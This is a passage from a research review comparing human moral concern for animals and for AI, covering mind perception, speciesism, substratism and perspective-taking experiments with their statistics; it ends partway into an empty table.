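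A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Four people rate a pig and a robot from 0 to 100 on how much each can feel and how much concern each deserves.

| Person | Feeling in the pig | Concern for the pig | Feeling in the robot | Concern for the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Cara | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Dan | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

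All four care about each being exactly as much as they think it feels. A study of which beings people care about would find this perfect relation and could fairly conclude that the same rule applies to pigs and robots. Yet the correlation between concern for the pig and concern for the robot is zero. Ada agrees with Ben only about the pig and with Cara only about the robot.

Following the same rule links the two kinds of concern only if people's beliefs about the two kinds of mind are themselves correlated. In the survey by Pauketat and Anthis, attributing mind to future AI correlated at .60 with support for policies that protect AI. Suppose that seeing minds in animals is just as closely related to concern for animals. If nothing else connects the two kinds of concern, then

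r between concern for animals and concern for AI = .60 × r between seeing minds in animals and seeing minds in AI × .60.

Even if people's beliefs about animal minds and machine minds correlated at .50, their moral concern for animals and for AI would correlate at only .18.

Differences between people are large enough to be worth explaining. Hankins and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Jaeger and Matti Wilks in which differences among the people judging accounted for nearly as much of the variation in judgments as differences among the beings they judged.

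The data behind *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* could help answer the question directly. The average participant rated seven AIs and two or three animals, so researchers could test whether participants who saw more experience in animals also saw more in AIs. The paper reports differences between entities but not this correlation. Researchers could also use the ratings of the rock and the plate to check how far some people give high numbers to everything.

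### The anthropomorphism questionnaire

Anthropomorphism means attributing human-like mental capacities to nonhumans. Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley built a questionnaire to measure how prone people are to it, and reported in *Who Sees Human?* (2010) that people's scores predict how much moral care and concern they show an agent.

The questionnaire has 15 questions about animals, nature and technology, such as to what extent the average robot has consciousness, with answers from 0 to 10. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* explains that another 15 questions, such as how lethargic the average camera is, have nothing to do with minds. Researchers can use these to identify people who give high ratings regardless of the question.

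A total score combines seeing minds in animals with seeing them in machines, so it can't show whether the two go together. They may be separate tendencies. Most biologists would agree that a cheetah has some emotions, but very few people of any profession think that a car has intentions. Someone may score high on the animal questions because they know a lot about animals, and low on the rest for equally good reasons. Factor analyses also group the technology questions with the nature questions and separate both from the animal questions, so people's answers about robots resemble their answers about mountains more than their answers about fish. The factor analysis of the moral circle likewise grouped robots with apple trees.

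The questionnaire's internal consistency does not show whether answers about animals are related to answers about nature and technology. In the brain study α was .80, which implies an average correlation of about .21 between questions. If five questions were about animals and ten about nature and technology, the same average and α would result if questions within each group correlated at .40 and questions from different groups did not correlate at all.

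The shorter version that Pauketat and Anthis used gives a better hint. Its eight questions had an α of .78, which implies an average correlation of about .31 between questions. If half of them were about animals and the two halves were unrelated, questions within each half would have to correlate at about .72 to produce that α. That is very high for single questions, so the halves were probably linked. If questions within each half correlated at a more ordinary .45, the two halves would correlate at about .34. By the formula above, that would produce a correlation of only .12 between concern for animals and concern for AI. The estimate is rough, and a habit of giving high ratings could account for part of the link between the halves.

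Pauketat and Anthis expected people who anthropomorphise more to give AI more moral consideration. Of the nine outcomes they measured, anthropomorphism predicted only how much mind people saw in current AI and how much they valued its feelings. It did not predict how much mind they saw in future AI (β = .08), whether they excluded AI from justice (β = -.07) or how wide their moral circle was (β = .07).

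The results for current AI are partly circular, because asking how conscious the average robot is comes close to asking whether current AI has feelings. But for the other outcomes, the regressions were a strict test of anthropomorphism, because Pauketat and Anthis entered it at the same step as techno-animism, and the two overlap. Techno-animism predicted seeing mind in future AI (β = .28), so including it may have weakened the measured link between anthropomorphism and that outcome. However, a belief that technology can have a spirit gives no reason to expect a person to see more mind in pigs.

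One limit on all such results is that few people see much feeling in current AI. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* cites a national survey in which about 10 per cent of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient. If almost everyone answers close to zero, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. Questions about future AI avoid this problem. In the 2022 survey, ratings of future AI's mind averaged 55 out of 100 and varied widely, but anthropomorphism did not predict them.

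A questionnaire may also miss the kind of mind perception that affects behaviour. *Imagining Others’ Minds*, a study of children's role play, suggests that perceiving an animated object as if it had a mind may differ from stating that it has one. For example, someone may feel sorry for a robot that falls downstairs and still rate its consciousness at 0.

A callous personality may affect how much feeling people see in animals and machines. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine a humanlike household robot that had broken down. Participants who scored higher on psychopathy, a trait marked by callousness towards others, thought the robot less capable of feeling pleasure. The relation was about as strong as a correlation of -.30. In an earlier survey, people high in psychopathy saw less capacity for experience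 in animals and other humans, but the survey found no such relation for robots. Tanibe and colleagues suspect this was because nearly everyone rated robots' capacity for experience very low.

This is some of the better evidence for a trait that affects how people see both kinds of mind, but the trait alone could explain only a weak link between seeing feelings in animals and seeing them in robots. If psychopathy also correlated at -.30 with seeing feelings in animals, it would produce a correlation of only .09 between the two.

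### Diet and the minds of animals

Vegetarians and vegans see more mind in animals than meat eaters do, and not only in the animals that people eat. In their first study, Hankins and colleagues asked 41 students at the University of York to place photographs of animals on a scale from 0 to 100, once for experience and once for agency. The 19 students who were vegetarian or vegan rated a set of eight animals, including pigs and dogs, about 10 points higher than the meat eaters did. They rated a second set, which ranged from chimpanzees to flies, about 7 points higher.

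Vegetarians, like meat eaters, attributed much less mind to flies and spiders than to horses. Across both groups, close relatives of humans scored about 44 points higher than distant ones. The difference between vegetarians and meat eaters narrowly missed significance for a set that included frogspawn and eggs, but the sample was small.

In the second study, Hankins and colleagues also measured moral standing. They asked 146 British adults, half of them vegetarian or vegan, about five popular animals, such as rabbits and robins, and five unpopular ones, such as rats and wasps. They scored moral standing from 4 to 28 by adding up how strongly participants agreed with statements about each animal, for example that it is wrong for people to harm it. Vegetarians and vegans gave the animals an average score of 25.2, and meat eaters gave them 21.4.

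Seeing more mind explained only part of this gap. Among people who saw the same amount of mind in an animal, those who avoided meat still gave unpopular animals 4.2 points more moral standing and popular ones 1.4 points more. These average 2.8 points, about three-quarters of the original 3.7-point gap. Random error in the ratings of mind would understate how much of the gap they explain, but the ratings were fairly reliable, so this cannot account for most of the remaining difference. Vegetarians seem to care more about a wasp mainly for reasons other than seeing more mind in it.

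If vegetarians also see more mind in AI, that would support a general readiness to see minds. The 2022 survey found no significant difference by diet in how much mind people saw in future AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.2 points less for people with restricted diets to 12.0 points more, which includes both zero and the gaps of 7 and 10 points that Hankins and colleagues found for animals. The survey therefore cannot show whether vegetarians see more mind only in animals or see just as much extra mind in machines.

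### Motivated denial

Most people like animals and most also eat them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. The usual explanation is that people live with this conflict through motivated denial, because deciding that pigs do not suffer much is easier than giving up meat. Denial would explain why classing an animal as food makes people think it is less capable of suffering.

The theory predicts that meat eaters will see less mind in a pig than in a dog and that vegetarians, who have no meat eating to justify, will not. In two earlier studies, vegetarians did attribute equal minds to food animals and other animals. Hankins and colleagues paired food animals with similar ones that people in Britain rarely eat: pigs with dogs, cows with horses, tuna with dogfish and chickens with peacocks. Participants rated the food animals' minds about 6 points lower on the 100-point scale, but the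 gap was about the same for vegetarians and meat eaters. Forty-one students are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. Even so, the result suggests that people who don't want to eat food animals can still see less mind in them.

Motivated denial also does not easily explain why meat eaters saw less mind in flies and chimpanzees, which hardly anyone in Britain eats. People who deny that pigs feel much may have to extend the denial to other animals to stay consistent. It is equally possible that people who see minds in all kinds of animals are more likely to give up meat. If so, diet is partly a result of seeing minds, and could be a sign of a disposition to see them in machines too.

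There is little direct evidence of motivated denial of sentience in AI. Pauketat and Anthis noted in 2022 that nobody had empirically studied the denial of AI sentience. Caviola predicted that such denial could appear if recognising sentient AI became expensive, but he did not test this.

People who eat animals see less mind in them, but the surveys suggest that this kind of denial is not yet common among people who use AI. In the 2022 survey, people who more often used AI or read and watched things about it saw more mind in future AI (β = .19) and excluded AI from justice less (β = -.19). In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, people more familiar with AI gave it slightly more moral patiency, even when they saw the same amount of mind in it. However, people who like AI may seek it out, which would hide a weak tendency to denial. Most people also have no reason to feel guilty about using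 a chatbot as long as they are sure that it feels nothing.

Experiments with robots show that how people treat a being can change how much mind they see in it. Tanibe and colleagues asked some participants to imagine repairing a broken household robot and others to imagine moving it to the next room. Those who imagined repairing it themselves thought it more capable of pleasure and were more reluctant to throw it away. Imagining that a relative repaired it had no such effect. The difference in ratings was smaller, and not significant, when the researchers averaged all the questions about experience instead of using only the one about pleasure.

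Harm can have the same effect as help. In earlier experiments by Adrian Ward and colleagues, people saw a greater capacity for pain in a robot when someone in a story harmed it. The opposite happens with animals that people class as food. The likely reason is that the participants gained nothing from the harm and so had no need to excuse it. A fairer test of motivated denial would give people something to lose. For example, researchers could tell regular users of a chatbot that recognising its feelings would double its price or limit the hours it could work, and measure how much feeling they saw in it.

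If this test succeeded, animals and AI would have another psychological process in common, but concern for the two might become less closely linked. People deny the minds of the beings they benefit from, and different people benefit from different beings. A farmer who never uses AI would have a motive to doubt that pigs feel, but not that chatbots do. A vegan whose company depends on AI labour would have the opposite motive.

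## Experiments in which the being has a mind like a human's

People may care less about chimpanzees and robots than about humans only because they think chimpanzees and robots have lesser minds. Psychologists can test this by describing an animal or a machine whose mind equals a human's. Suppose a man says he would save a person before a chimpanzee because a person can make plans and grieve. If the psychologists describe a chimpanzee that can do both just as well, his reason no longer applies and he should have no preference. If he still picks the person, something else must be influencing him.

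The test works only if participants accept that the being has a mind like a human's. Someone who thinks no chimpanzee could grieve, whatever the story says, can still favour humans because of their minds. In the experiments on animals, most participants seem to have accepted that the minds were equal, and most favoured humans anyway. In the experiments on robots, participants also favoured humans, but they did not believe that the robots had minds like theirs.

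### Humans and chimpanzees with equal minds

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reported six studies of why people value animals less than humans. In one, 250 Americans read about scientists who studied how chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans solve puzzles. Some of these humans and chimpanzees acted on instinct and had no self-awareness. Others had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as grief. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had "the exact same mental capacities" and that all of them could suffer equally. Participants then imagined patients with a lethal disease and only enough medicine to save one. They rated which patient they should save on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that both choices were equally right.

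When both patients had the more advanced minds, 78 per cent favoured the human, 19 per cent thought either choice equally right and 3 per cent favoured the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 66 per cent still favoured the human.

All of these minds were below the typical human level, so people might still treat an animal with a normal human mind as an equal. The researchers asked another 253 Americans to imagine a technology that could give a chimpanzee a typical human's mind or a superior one. The last column of the table gives the effect size d, which here is the number of standard deviations between the average answer and the neutral midpoint. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

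| Whose mind was superior | Favoured the human | Either equally right | Favoured the chimpanzee | Average answer (1 to 7) | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The human's | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 2.01 | 1.64 |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% | 2.50 | 1.07 |
| The chimpanzee's | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% | 3.26 | 0.42 |

When the human had the superior mind, the average answer was 1.99 points from the midpoint, toward saving the human. When the minds were equal, it was 1.50 points, so about three quarters of the preference remained. The true share may be somewhat smaller, because the scale stops at 1 and people who felt very strongly about saving the human with the superior mind could not give a more extreme answer.

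Participants cared about the patients' minds, especially when the patients were animals. When both patients were chimpanzees, 62 per cent favoured the one with the better mind, compared with 51 per cent when both were human. Caviola and colleagues point out that applying this standard more to animals than to humans could itself be speciesist.

In the first of these studies, people who scored higher on the Speciesism Scale favoured the human more strongly, including when the minds were equal. This is some evidence against Piazza's claim that the scale mostly measures approval of using animals, since nobody in the story was using the chimpanzees for human benefit.

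To check that participants accepted that the beings had equal minds, the researchers asked them to rate each being's mental capacities from 0 to 100. In the first study, they excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees at least 5 points below humans of the same mental level. Including these people did not change the pattern of results. However, equal ratings may show only that participants remembered the instructions or gave the answer the researchers seemed to want. Some participants may also have worried about how it would look to let a disabled person die to save an ape. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole preference, though both could have added to it.

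### Loyalty to humans and bias against animals

A preference for humans that remains when minds are equal could take several forms, not all of which would apply to AI. Some philosophers hold that an individual's moral status depends on the typical mind of its species. On this view, a severely impaired human outranks a brilliant chimpanzee because the typical human is more intelligent than the typical chimpanzee. Caviola and colleagues tested this idea on 559 Americans, using invented extraterrestrials called Atlans. Some participants were told that typical Atlans were as intelligent as humans, and others that typical Atlans had only basic minds. In both groups, the Atlan who needed help could differ from the typical Atlan.

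Whether the Atlans came from an intelligent or a simple species made no significant difference. About 55 per cent of participants favoured humans over Atlans from the intelligent species (effect size 0.65), and 60 per cent favoured humans over Atlans from the simple one (0.80). A third group chose between humans and monkeys, and 85 per cent favoured the humans (1.51).

Monkeys thus fared much worse than aliens with similar minds. In a follow-up with 249 people, 57 per cent were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35 per cent were willing to harm an Atlan. Participants rated typical monkeys and typical Atlans about equally for mental capacity and likeness to humans, but thought of the monkeys much more as animals. The researchers suggest that some people may be biased against animals simply because they are animals, although they consider this the weakest of their findings.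 Such a bias would not affect robots, which people do not regard as animals. Attitudes to Atlans may therefore predict better than attitudes to monkeys how people would treat a robot they believed had a mind.

The researchers also asked what members of other species should do. In one story, an accident had trapped some humans and some chimpanzees of similar ability, and one rescuer could bring food to only one group. There were 394 participants. Of those who read about a human rescuer, 79 per cent thought the rescuer should feed the humans, while 60 per cent of those who read about a chimpanzee rescuer thought it should feed the chimpanzees. Many people apparently think that each species should put its own members first, much as parents put their own children first without thinking other children worth less.

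Participants excused this kind of loyalty more readily in humans, so it does not fully explain the results. In a study of 214 people, in which the beings described had equally advanced minds, 56 per cent thought a human should save a human before an Atlan, but only 40 per cent thought an Atlan should save an Atlan before a human. A small minority seemed to value humans more regardless of who was choosing. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a member of a third species, 72 per cent said it should toss a coin, 18 per cent said it should save the human and 10 per cent said it should save the other being.

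### Sacrificing a few to save more of the same kind

In any choice between a human and an animal, people can favor their own species. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, review experiments that avoid this by making the victims and the beneficiaries members of the same species. The experiments tested whether ordinary people accept an idea discussed by the philosopher Robert Nozick, that humans have rights which forbid killing one to save several, while for animals only the total benefit counts.

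In one experiment, 918 participants imagined a virus that threatened 100 individuals. Scientists could develop a vaccine only by infecting and killing 10 healthy members of the same species. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs, with dogs, squirrels and chimpanzees in between. In a separate study, participants rated sacrificing 10 to save 100 at an average of 5.83 for paintings or chairs, 4.70 for animals and 3.28 for humans. People therefore object to killing animals for a greater good, but less than they object to killing humans.

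The difference might come from the belief that animals have simpler minds or suffer less. To test the explanation about simpler minds, the researchers gave 103 people the vaccine story, about either chimpanzees with fairly high mental capacities or humans with lower ones. Participants still thought it more wrong to sacrifice the humans, although they rated the chimpanzees' capacities higher. Kahane and Caviola report averages of 3.64 for the humans and 6.72 for the chimpanzees, which would be a very large effect. But the second average is hard to believe, because they report a standard deviation of 1.68 for it, and answers that average 6.72 on a seven-point scale cannot have a standard deviation above about 1.3. If the true average was similar to that for chimpanzees in the larger study, between 4.33 and 4.85, the effect size would be between 0.4 and 0.7.

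To test the role of suffering, one experiment asked 203 people to judge the sacrifice of either puppies, which felt pleasure and pain very strongly, or patients in a permanent vegetative state, who could feel neither. They rated killing the patients as more wrong than killing the puppies (3.10 versus 3.80, where lower means more wrong), an effect size of about 0.37. This is strong evidence that people protect humans for reasons beyond their capacity to suffer. It is weaker evidence that the reason is species, because a patient has relatives who would grieve and may once have had wishes about how to be treated.

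A further study of 124 people used process dissociation, a method that separates reluctance to harm from the wish to save as many as possible. It compares dilemmas in which killing leads to the best outcome with dilemmas in which it does not. Participants wanted to save the many about as much for animals as for humans, but they were much less reluctant to harm animals (d = 1.15), which explains most of the difference between humans and animals in these dilemmas. Nobody seems to have tested the vaccine story with robots.

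### Robots that people cannot tell from humans

In *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked how people would treat robots that look and behave exactly like humans. Most of their six experiments measured how comfortable participants would feel as customers. They asked only in the last one whether it would be wrong to harm or control the robot.

| Study | People | What participants rated | Averages | d |
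| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 204 | Comfort in dealing with the being in a photograph | Human 7.01, robot 5.67 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 301 | Comfort in a pharmacy that employs it | Human 9.11, robot 5.35 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 201 | The service in a health shop that employs it | Human 6.83, robot 5.27 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 200 | Comfort in a store with robot staff, after a video on whether robots could have minds | "They could" 5.11, "they could not" 3.88 | About 0.45 |
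| 5 | 610 | The service in a store that employs it | Human 6.44, robot 5.67 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 519 | How wrong it is to harm, exploit or control the robot (0 to 100) | Ordinary robot 51, robot in a radioactive mine 35 | 0.57 |

Studies 1, 2, 3 and 5 used photographs of real people. Some participants believed the photograph showed a human and others believed it showed an advanced robot, so any difference between the two groups' responses had to come from the label. In each study, participants preferred the human. In Studies 1 and 2, they also preferred the imaginary advanced robot to robots that already exist.

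In Study 2, participants rated the extent to which the employee had consciousness and a soul. The human averaged 8.60 out of 10 and the robot 1.68. In Study 3, participants also rated empathy and the ability to experience meaning, and the averages were 7.01 for the human and 1.72 for the robot. Participants thus preferred a human to a robot they thought had almost no inner life.

The descriptions gave participants little reason to think that the robot could feel anything. In Study 2, participants read only that the robot could assist customers, answer questions and work as a cashier. In Study 3, they read that such robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way" and could pass as human in long conversations. Study 6 added that the robots were mentally indistinguishable too, but the details were again about how they act and talk. A participant could accept all of this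 and still consistently think that the robot feels nothing.

De Freitas and colleagues argue from Study 3 that people rate the robot's service lower because it is not biological and so seems to lack a mind. When they controlled for how biological and how conscious the employee seemed, the difference in service ratings disappeared. But asking whether the employee is "a biological being" is nearly the same as asking whether it is a robot, so controlling for the answer would remove most of the difference between the two groups whatever its cause.

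Study 4 is better evidence, because it changed people's beliefs. Participants watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and then wrote why the argument was probably true. Those who heard that robots could have minds believed it more (6.36 out of 10, against 3.02), felt more comfortable with robot staff and were more willing to have a robot as a companion. Fifty per cent of them chose to support an organisation that promotes humanlike robots, compared with 40 per cent of the other group, but this difference was not significant.

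In Study 5, some participants first judged the employee as a human and then learned that it was a robot. They rated it as low as people who had known from the start. Two days earlier, all participants had completed a version of the Speciesism Scale with "robots" in place of "animals". The roughly two thirds with higher scores rated the robot's service 1.27 points below the human's, while the rest made no significant distinction. This pattern did not appear among participants who learned late that the employee was a robot. The scores measure bias against robots, not speciesism towards animals, despite the paper's title. Had the researchers also used the original scale, they could have tested whether people who are more speciesist towards animals also rate robots lower.

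In Study 6, one group read that the robots worked in radioactive mines, where radiation gradually killed them, another read that the robots eventually died from ordinary wear, and a third read nothing about death. The group that read about the mines thought the robots less able to understand harm (40 out of 100, compared with 47 and 49) and thought it less wrong to mistreat them. The researchers see this as motivated denial, like that of meat eaters. But participants had nothing to gain from the mines, and may have assumed that nobody would design a mining robot that understood what was happening to it. The lower ratings of the robots' minds accounted for only a quarter to a third of the fall in concern.

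Study 6 included no humans for comparison. But on similar questions in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, adult humans scored 95 and the robot puppy Jennie scored 36, so a perfectly humanlike robot's score of 51 would be closer to the puppy's.

### How the two biases compare

When minds were equal, people favoured humans over chimpanzees with an effect size of 1.07. Effect sizes for favouring humans over robots ranged from 0.30 to 1.52. These figures can't be used to tell which bias is larger, because the questions and methods differed. Participants decided who should live in the chimpanzee case and where they would like to shop in the robot case, and someone who hates buying medicine from a robot might still save it from a fire. The forced choice between two lives also made participants compare them directly, whereas those who rated the robot never had to rank it against a human.

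It is more useful to compare how much each bias depends on beliefs about minds. For chimpanzees, making the minds equal removed about a quarter of the preference for humans. For robots, we can make a rough estimate from Study 4, in which the video changed belief in robot minds by 3.34 points and comfort by 1.23, or 0.37 points of comfort per point of belief. In Study 2, the human and the robot differed by 6.92 points in perceived consciousness and soul. At the same rate, closing that gap would raise comfort with the robot by about 2.5 points, two thirds of the 3.76-point difference in comfort between the robot and the human.

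This estimate combines two studies that used different robots and slightly different questions, and it concerns comfort, not moral concern. It could easily be far off. Still, it suggests that doubt about minds explains much more of the bias against robots than of the bias against animals. That would be surprising if both biases came mainly from loyalty to one's own species.

### When people do not accept the machine's mind

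People also rate AI low on consciousness when the setting is not a shop or pharmacy. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which 3,455 people imagined future AI whose behaviour, appearance and functions matched a human's. On average, they rated it about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Many people gave the more advanced systems very low ratings and others gave them very high ones, so the average combines people who accept the mind in the story with people who reject it.

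Participants were more willing to attribute consciousness to an AI when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. The increase was largest when a human had gradually become the AI while keeping their memories. People seem more willing to believe that a machine has a mind if it comes from something they already accept as a mind.

In *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, Sytsma and Snater asked 886 people from more than 100 countries to imagine a duplicate of themselves. Some imagined an android with a perfect computer simulation of their brain, and others imagined a molecule-by-molecule physical copy. The duplicates had the same origin and appearance and differed mainly in what they were made of.

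| Statement about the duplicate (1 = disagree strongly, 7 = agree strongly) | Android | Physical copy | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Would be alive | 4.47 | 4.96 | 0.23 |
| Would deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 | 0.28 |
| Would be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 | Not significant |

Of 25 statements, only those about pain, life and rights showed a reliable difference. People leaned slightly towards thinking that even the android would feel pain, and the effect of material was small. The effect may be larger than measured, because only the people who read about the physical copy also read that the scientists could not duplicate a soul, which may have lowered their ratings.

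Participants' ratings of the android dropped about as much for rights as for capacity to feel pain, as one would expect if people withheld rights because they doubted that it could feel pain. The averages cannot confirm this, since the people who doubted the pain may not be the ones who withheld rights. Researchers could settle the question with Sytsma and Snater's data by comparing only people who were equally sure that their duplicate would feel pain.

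People sometimes avoid harming an AI even when they doubt that it can suffer. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with the AI model GPT-4o. In each round they could earn a small bonus by harming it, and it then produced vivid descriptions of suffering. Most participants were sceptical that AIs can suffer, yet the average participant chose harm in 1.4 of the three rounds. Some may have held back to avoid reading unpleasant text or looking cruel.

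Women were more reluctant than men to harm the AI, and people who scored higher for psychopathy were more willing to harm it. Women are also less speciesist than men, so this difference between women and men supports a shared influence on attitudes to animals and AI. The 2022 survey supported this less well, because women in it were at least as inclined as men to exclude AI from justice.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

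A preference for one's own species would explain why people favour humans over both chimpanzees and robots. So would two unrelated causes, speciesism towards chimpanzees and doubt that silicon robots can feel. A robot differs from a human in both species and material, so comparing humans with robots cannot separate these explanations. The choices in the table would distinguish between them. Each column gives the choice to expect if that explanation alone were true and participants read that both beings have equal minds.

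| Choice | People favour their own species | People doubt that silicon can feel | People give silicon minds less weight even if they feel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save a pig or its exact digital copy | No preference | The pig | The pig |
| Save an extraterrestrial or a robot | No preference | The extraterrestrial | The extraterrestrial |
| Whom a robot should save, a human or another robot | The other robot | The human | The human |
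| Save a pig or its digital copy, asking only people who accept that both feel | No preference | No preference | The pig |

Researchers have tried only one of these, the choice between a pig and its digital copy. People preferred one biological pig to roughly 1,000 digital ones. Doubt about whether digital pigs feel anything can explain this only if the doubt is extreme. Suppose a woman gives equal feelings equal weight and thinks there is a probability p that the digital pigs feel anything. The expected benefit of saving them equals that of saving one biological pig when their number reaches 1 ÷ p. If she thinks the probability is one in ten, she should switch to the digital pigs once there are more than ten. To switch only at 1,000, she would have to think the probability is one in a thousand.

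Many people probably are that certain that software cannot feel. A cautious person might also require more digital pigs than the formula implies before choosing to save them, because either all of them feel or none do, so saving them could be worth nothing. But someone who is unsure whether software can feel and still prefers saving one biological pig to saving hundreds of digital ones is probably giving silicon minds less weight, which is substratism.

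The last row of the table is the most direct test for substratism, but people who readily accept that a digital pig feels may be unusually sympathetic to machines, in which case their answers would understate everyone else's bias. Researchers could reduce this problem with a story that more people find believable, such as Harris's story about gradually replacing neurons with chips, but with a dog as the patient. Participants would then say whether the dog still feels pain and whether they would save it or an ordinary dog. If people who agreed that the altered dog feels as much as ever still chose the ordinary dog, neither loyalty to humans nor doubt about the altered dog's mind could explain their choice.

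## Experiments that try to change attitudes, and studies of children

If concern for animals and concern for AI depend on the same psychology, an appeal that works for one might also work for the other. Ladak and colleagues tried perspective taking, which means actively imagining what another being thinks and feels, for both animals and AI. They chose it because earlier experiments had found that it improves attitudes to many human groups, such as elderly people and ethnic minorities.

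### Imagining the life of a pig or a simulated brain

In one experiment, 271 Americans read an article about a farmed pig. The pig lived in a crowded indoor space, suffered physically and mentally from its confinement, and eventually went to slaughter. In the other, 273 other Americans read about a simulated human brain that people used as a factory worker. It suffered under unpleasant conditions until they shut it down as obsolete.

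The researchers randomly divided the readers of each article into three groups. They asked one group to imagine how the pig or the brain felt and to try to feel the full impact of what it had been through, asked another to stay objective and detached, and gave the third no instructions. The third group matters because most earlier experiments had compared perspective taking only with staying objective. Perspective taking can then seem to increase sympathy when the instruction to be detached has actually reduced it.

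Afterwards, participants rated their moral concern for farmed pigs or simulated brains and filled in the Speciesism Scale or the substratism questionnaire. All averages in the table are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Perspective taking | No instructions | Staying objective | Difference between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 | F = 1.53, p = .219 |
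| Speciesism | 2.98 | 3.27 | 2.86 | F = 2.35, p = .097 |
| Concern for simulated brains | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 | F = 0.10, p = .908 |
| Substratism | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 | F = 0.55, p = .575 |

F compares the differences between groups with the differences within them, and is usually near 1 when only chance is at work. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the instructions had no effect. Perspective taking had no statistically significant overall effect on attitudes to animals or to AI.

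Participants followed the instructions. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who took the pig's perspective rated their focus on its feelings at 4.17, compared with 2.73 for those who stayed objective. For the simulated brain, the ratings were 3.80 and 2.71.

The absence of an effect is less certain for the pig than for the simulated brain. The perspective-taking group showed 0.40 points more concern for pigs than the group given no instructions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.85. An experiment would need about 230 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.40 points, and this one had about 90. For the simulated brain, the group that took its perspective showed slightly less concern than the group given no instructions.

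### Effects through empathy and closeness

Ladak and colleagues also looked for indirect effects, in which the instructions change a feeling and the feeling changes the attitude. The two feelings they measured were empathic concern, the average of six emotions such as compassion and tenderness, and self-other overlap. For self-other overlap, participants chose the pair of overlapping circles that best showed how close they felt to the pig or the brain.

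An indirect effect is the product of two numbers: how much the instructions changed the feeling, and how strongly the feeling goes with the attitude among people who had the same instructions. Whatever the feelings do not account for is the direct effect, so

total effect = effect through empathic concern + effect through self-other overlap + direct effect.

The table gives standardised coefficients for perspective taking compared with staying objective. A positive number means that perspective taking went with a higher score. Higher scores are more favourable to the pig or the brain in the rows on concern, but less favourable in the rows on speciesism and substratism. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

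| Outcome | Through empathic concern | Through self-other overlap | Direct effect | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concern for farmed pigs | .09 | .07 | -.11 | .06 |
| Speciesism | -.04 | -.07 | .16 | .04 |
| Concern for simulated brains | .07 | .05 | -.14 | -.03 |
| Substratism | -.04 | -.05 | .02 | -.07 |

All the indirect effects were significant and favoured the pig or the brain. The direct effects went the other way, and those on speciesism and concern for simulated brains were also significant. Ladak and colleagues suggest that staying objective had its own benefit, which would have cancelled out the benefit of perspective taking. People who think calmly about a subject they have rarely considered may conclude that species or material doesn't matter morally.

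The indirect effects are weaker evidence than the total effects, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but could not assign empathy. Someone who already loves animals will probably feel more compassion while reading about the pig and also report more concern for pigs afterwards. Empathy and concern would then be correlated even if feeling more empathy did not increase concern.

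The same problem could make objectivity appear beneficial. Suppose perspective taking raises empathy by .20, and empathy is associated with concern at .50 only because animal lovers score high on both. The calculated indirect effect is then .10. If the instructions had no effect on concern, the total effect is zero, so the calculated direct effect must be -.10. The table shows a very similar pattern, although in this example neither perspective taking nor objectivity changed anyone's attitude.

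Ladak and colleagues recommend caution about cause and effect. When they repeated the analysis with controls for diet, pet ownership, politics and other characteristics, most of the indirect effects became only slightly smaller. But participants had not reported their attitudes before reading, so the analysis could not control for prior attitudes, the most likely confounder.

The group averages weakly suggest that trying to be objective reduces speciesism. People told to stay objective scored 2.86 on speciesism, compared with 3.27 for those given no instructions. On substratism the two groups scored almost the same, at 4.16 and 4.14. If objectivity helps, it may do so only for attitudes to animals, perhaps because most people already believe that pigs can suffer and need only think about what follows.

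The similar results suggest that people can feel compassion for a simulated brain, as they can for a pig, and that this compassion is associated with moral concern in both cases. But each experiment used different participants, so the results can't show whether people who feel compassion for pigs also feel it for machines.

### Telling people that an AI is autonomous or sentient

Changing what people believe about an AI has had clearer effects than asking them to imagine its feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. Some participants read that Corion was autonomous and could turn itself on, act independently and change its own goals. Others read that it was sentient, with senses, moods and emotions, and that a cool breeze had given it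 intense pleasure. The comparison groups read that Corion lacked these capacities. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

Two of the experiments varied one capacity each. The table gives the effect sizes, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Autonomous or not (254 people) | Sentient or not (256 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
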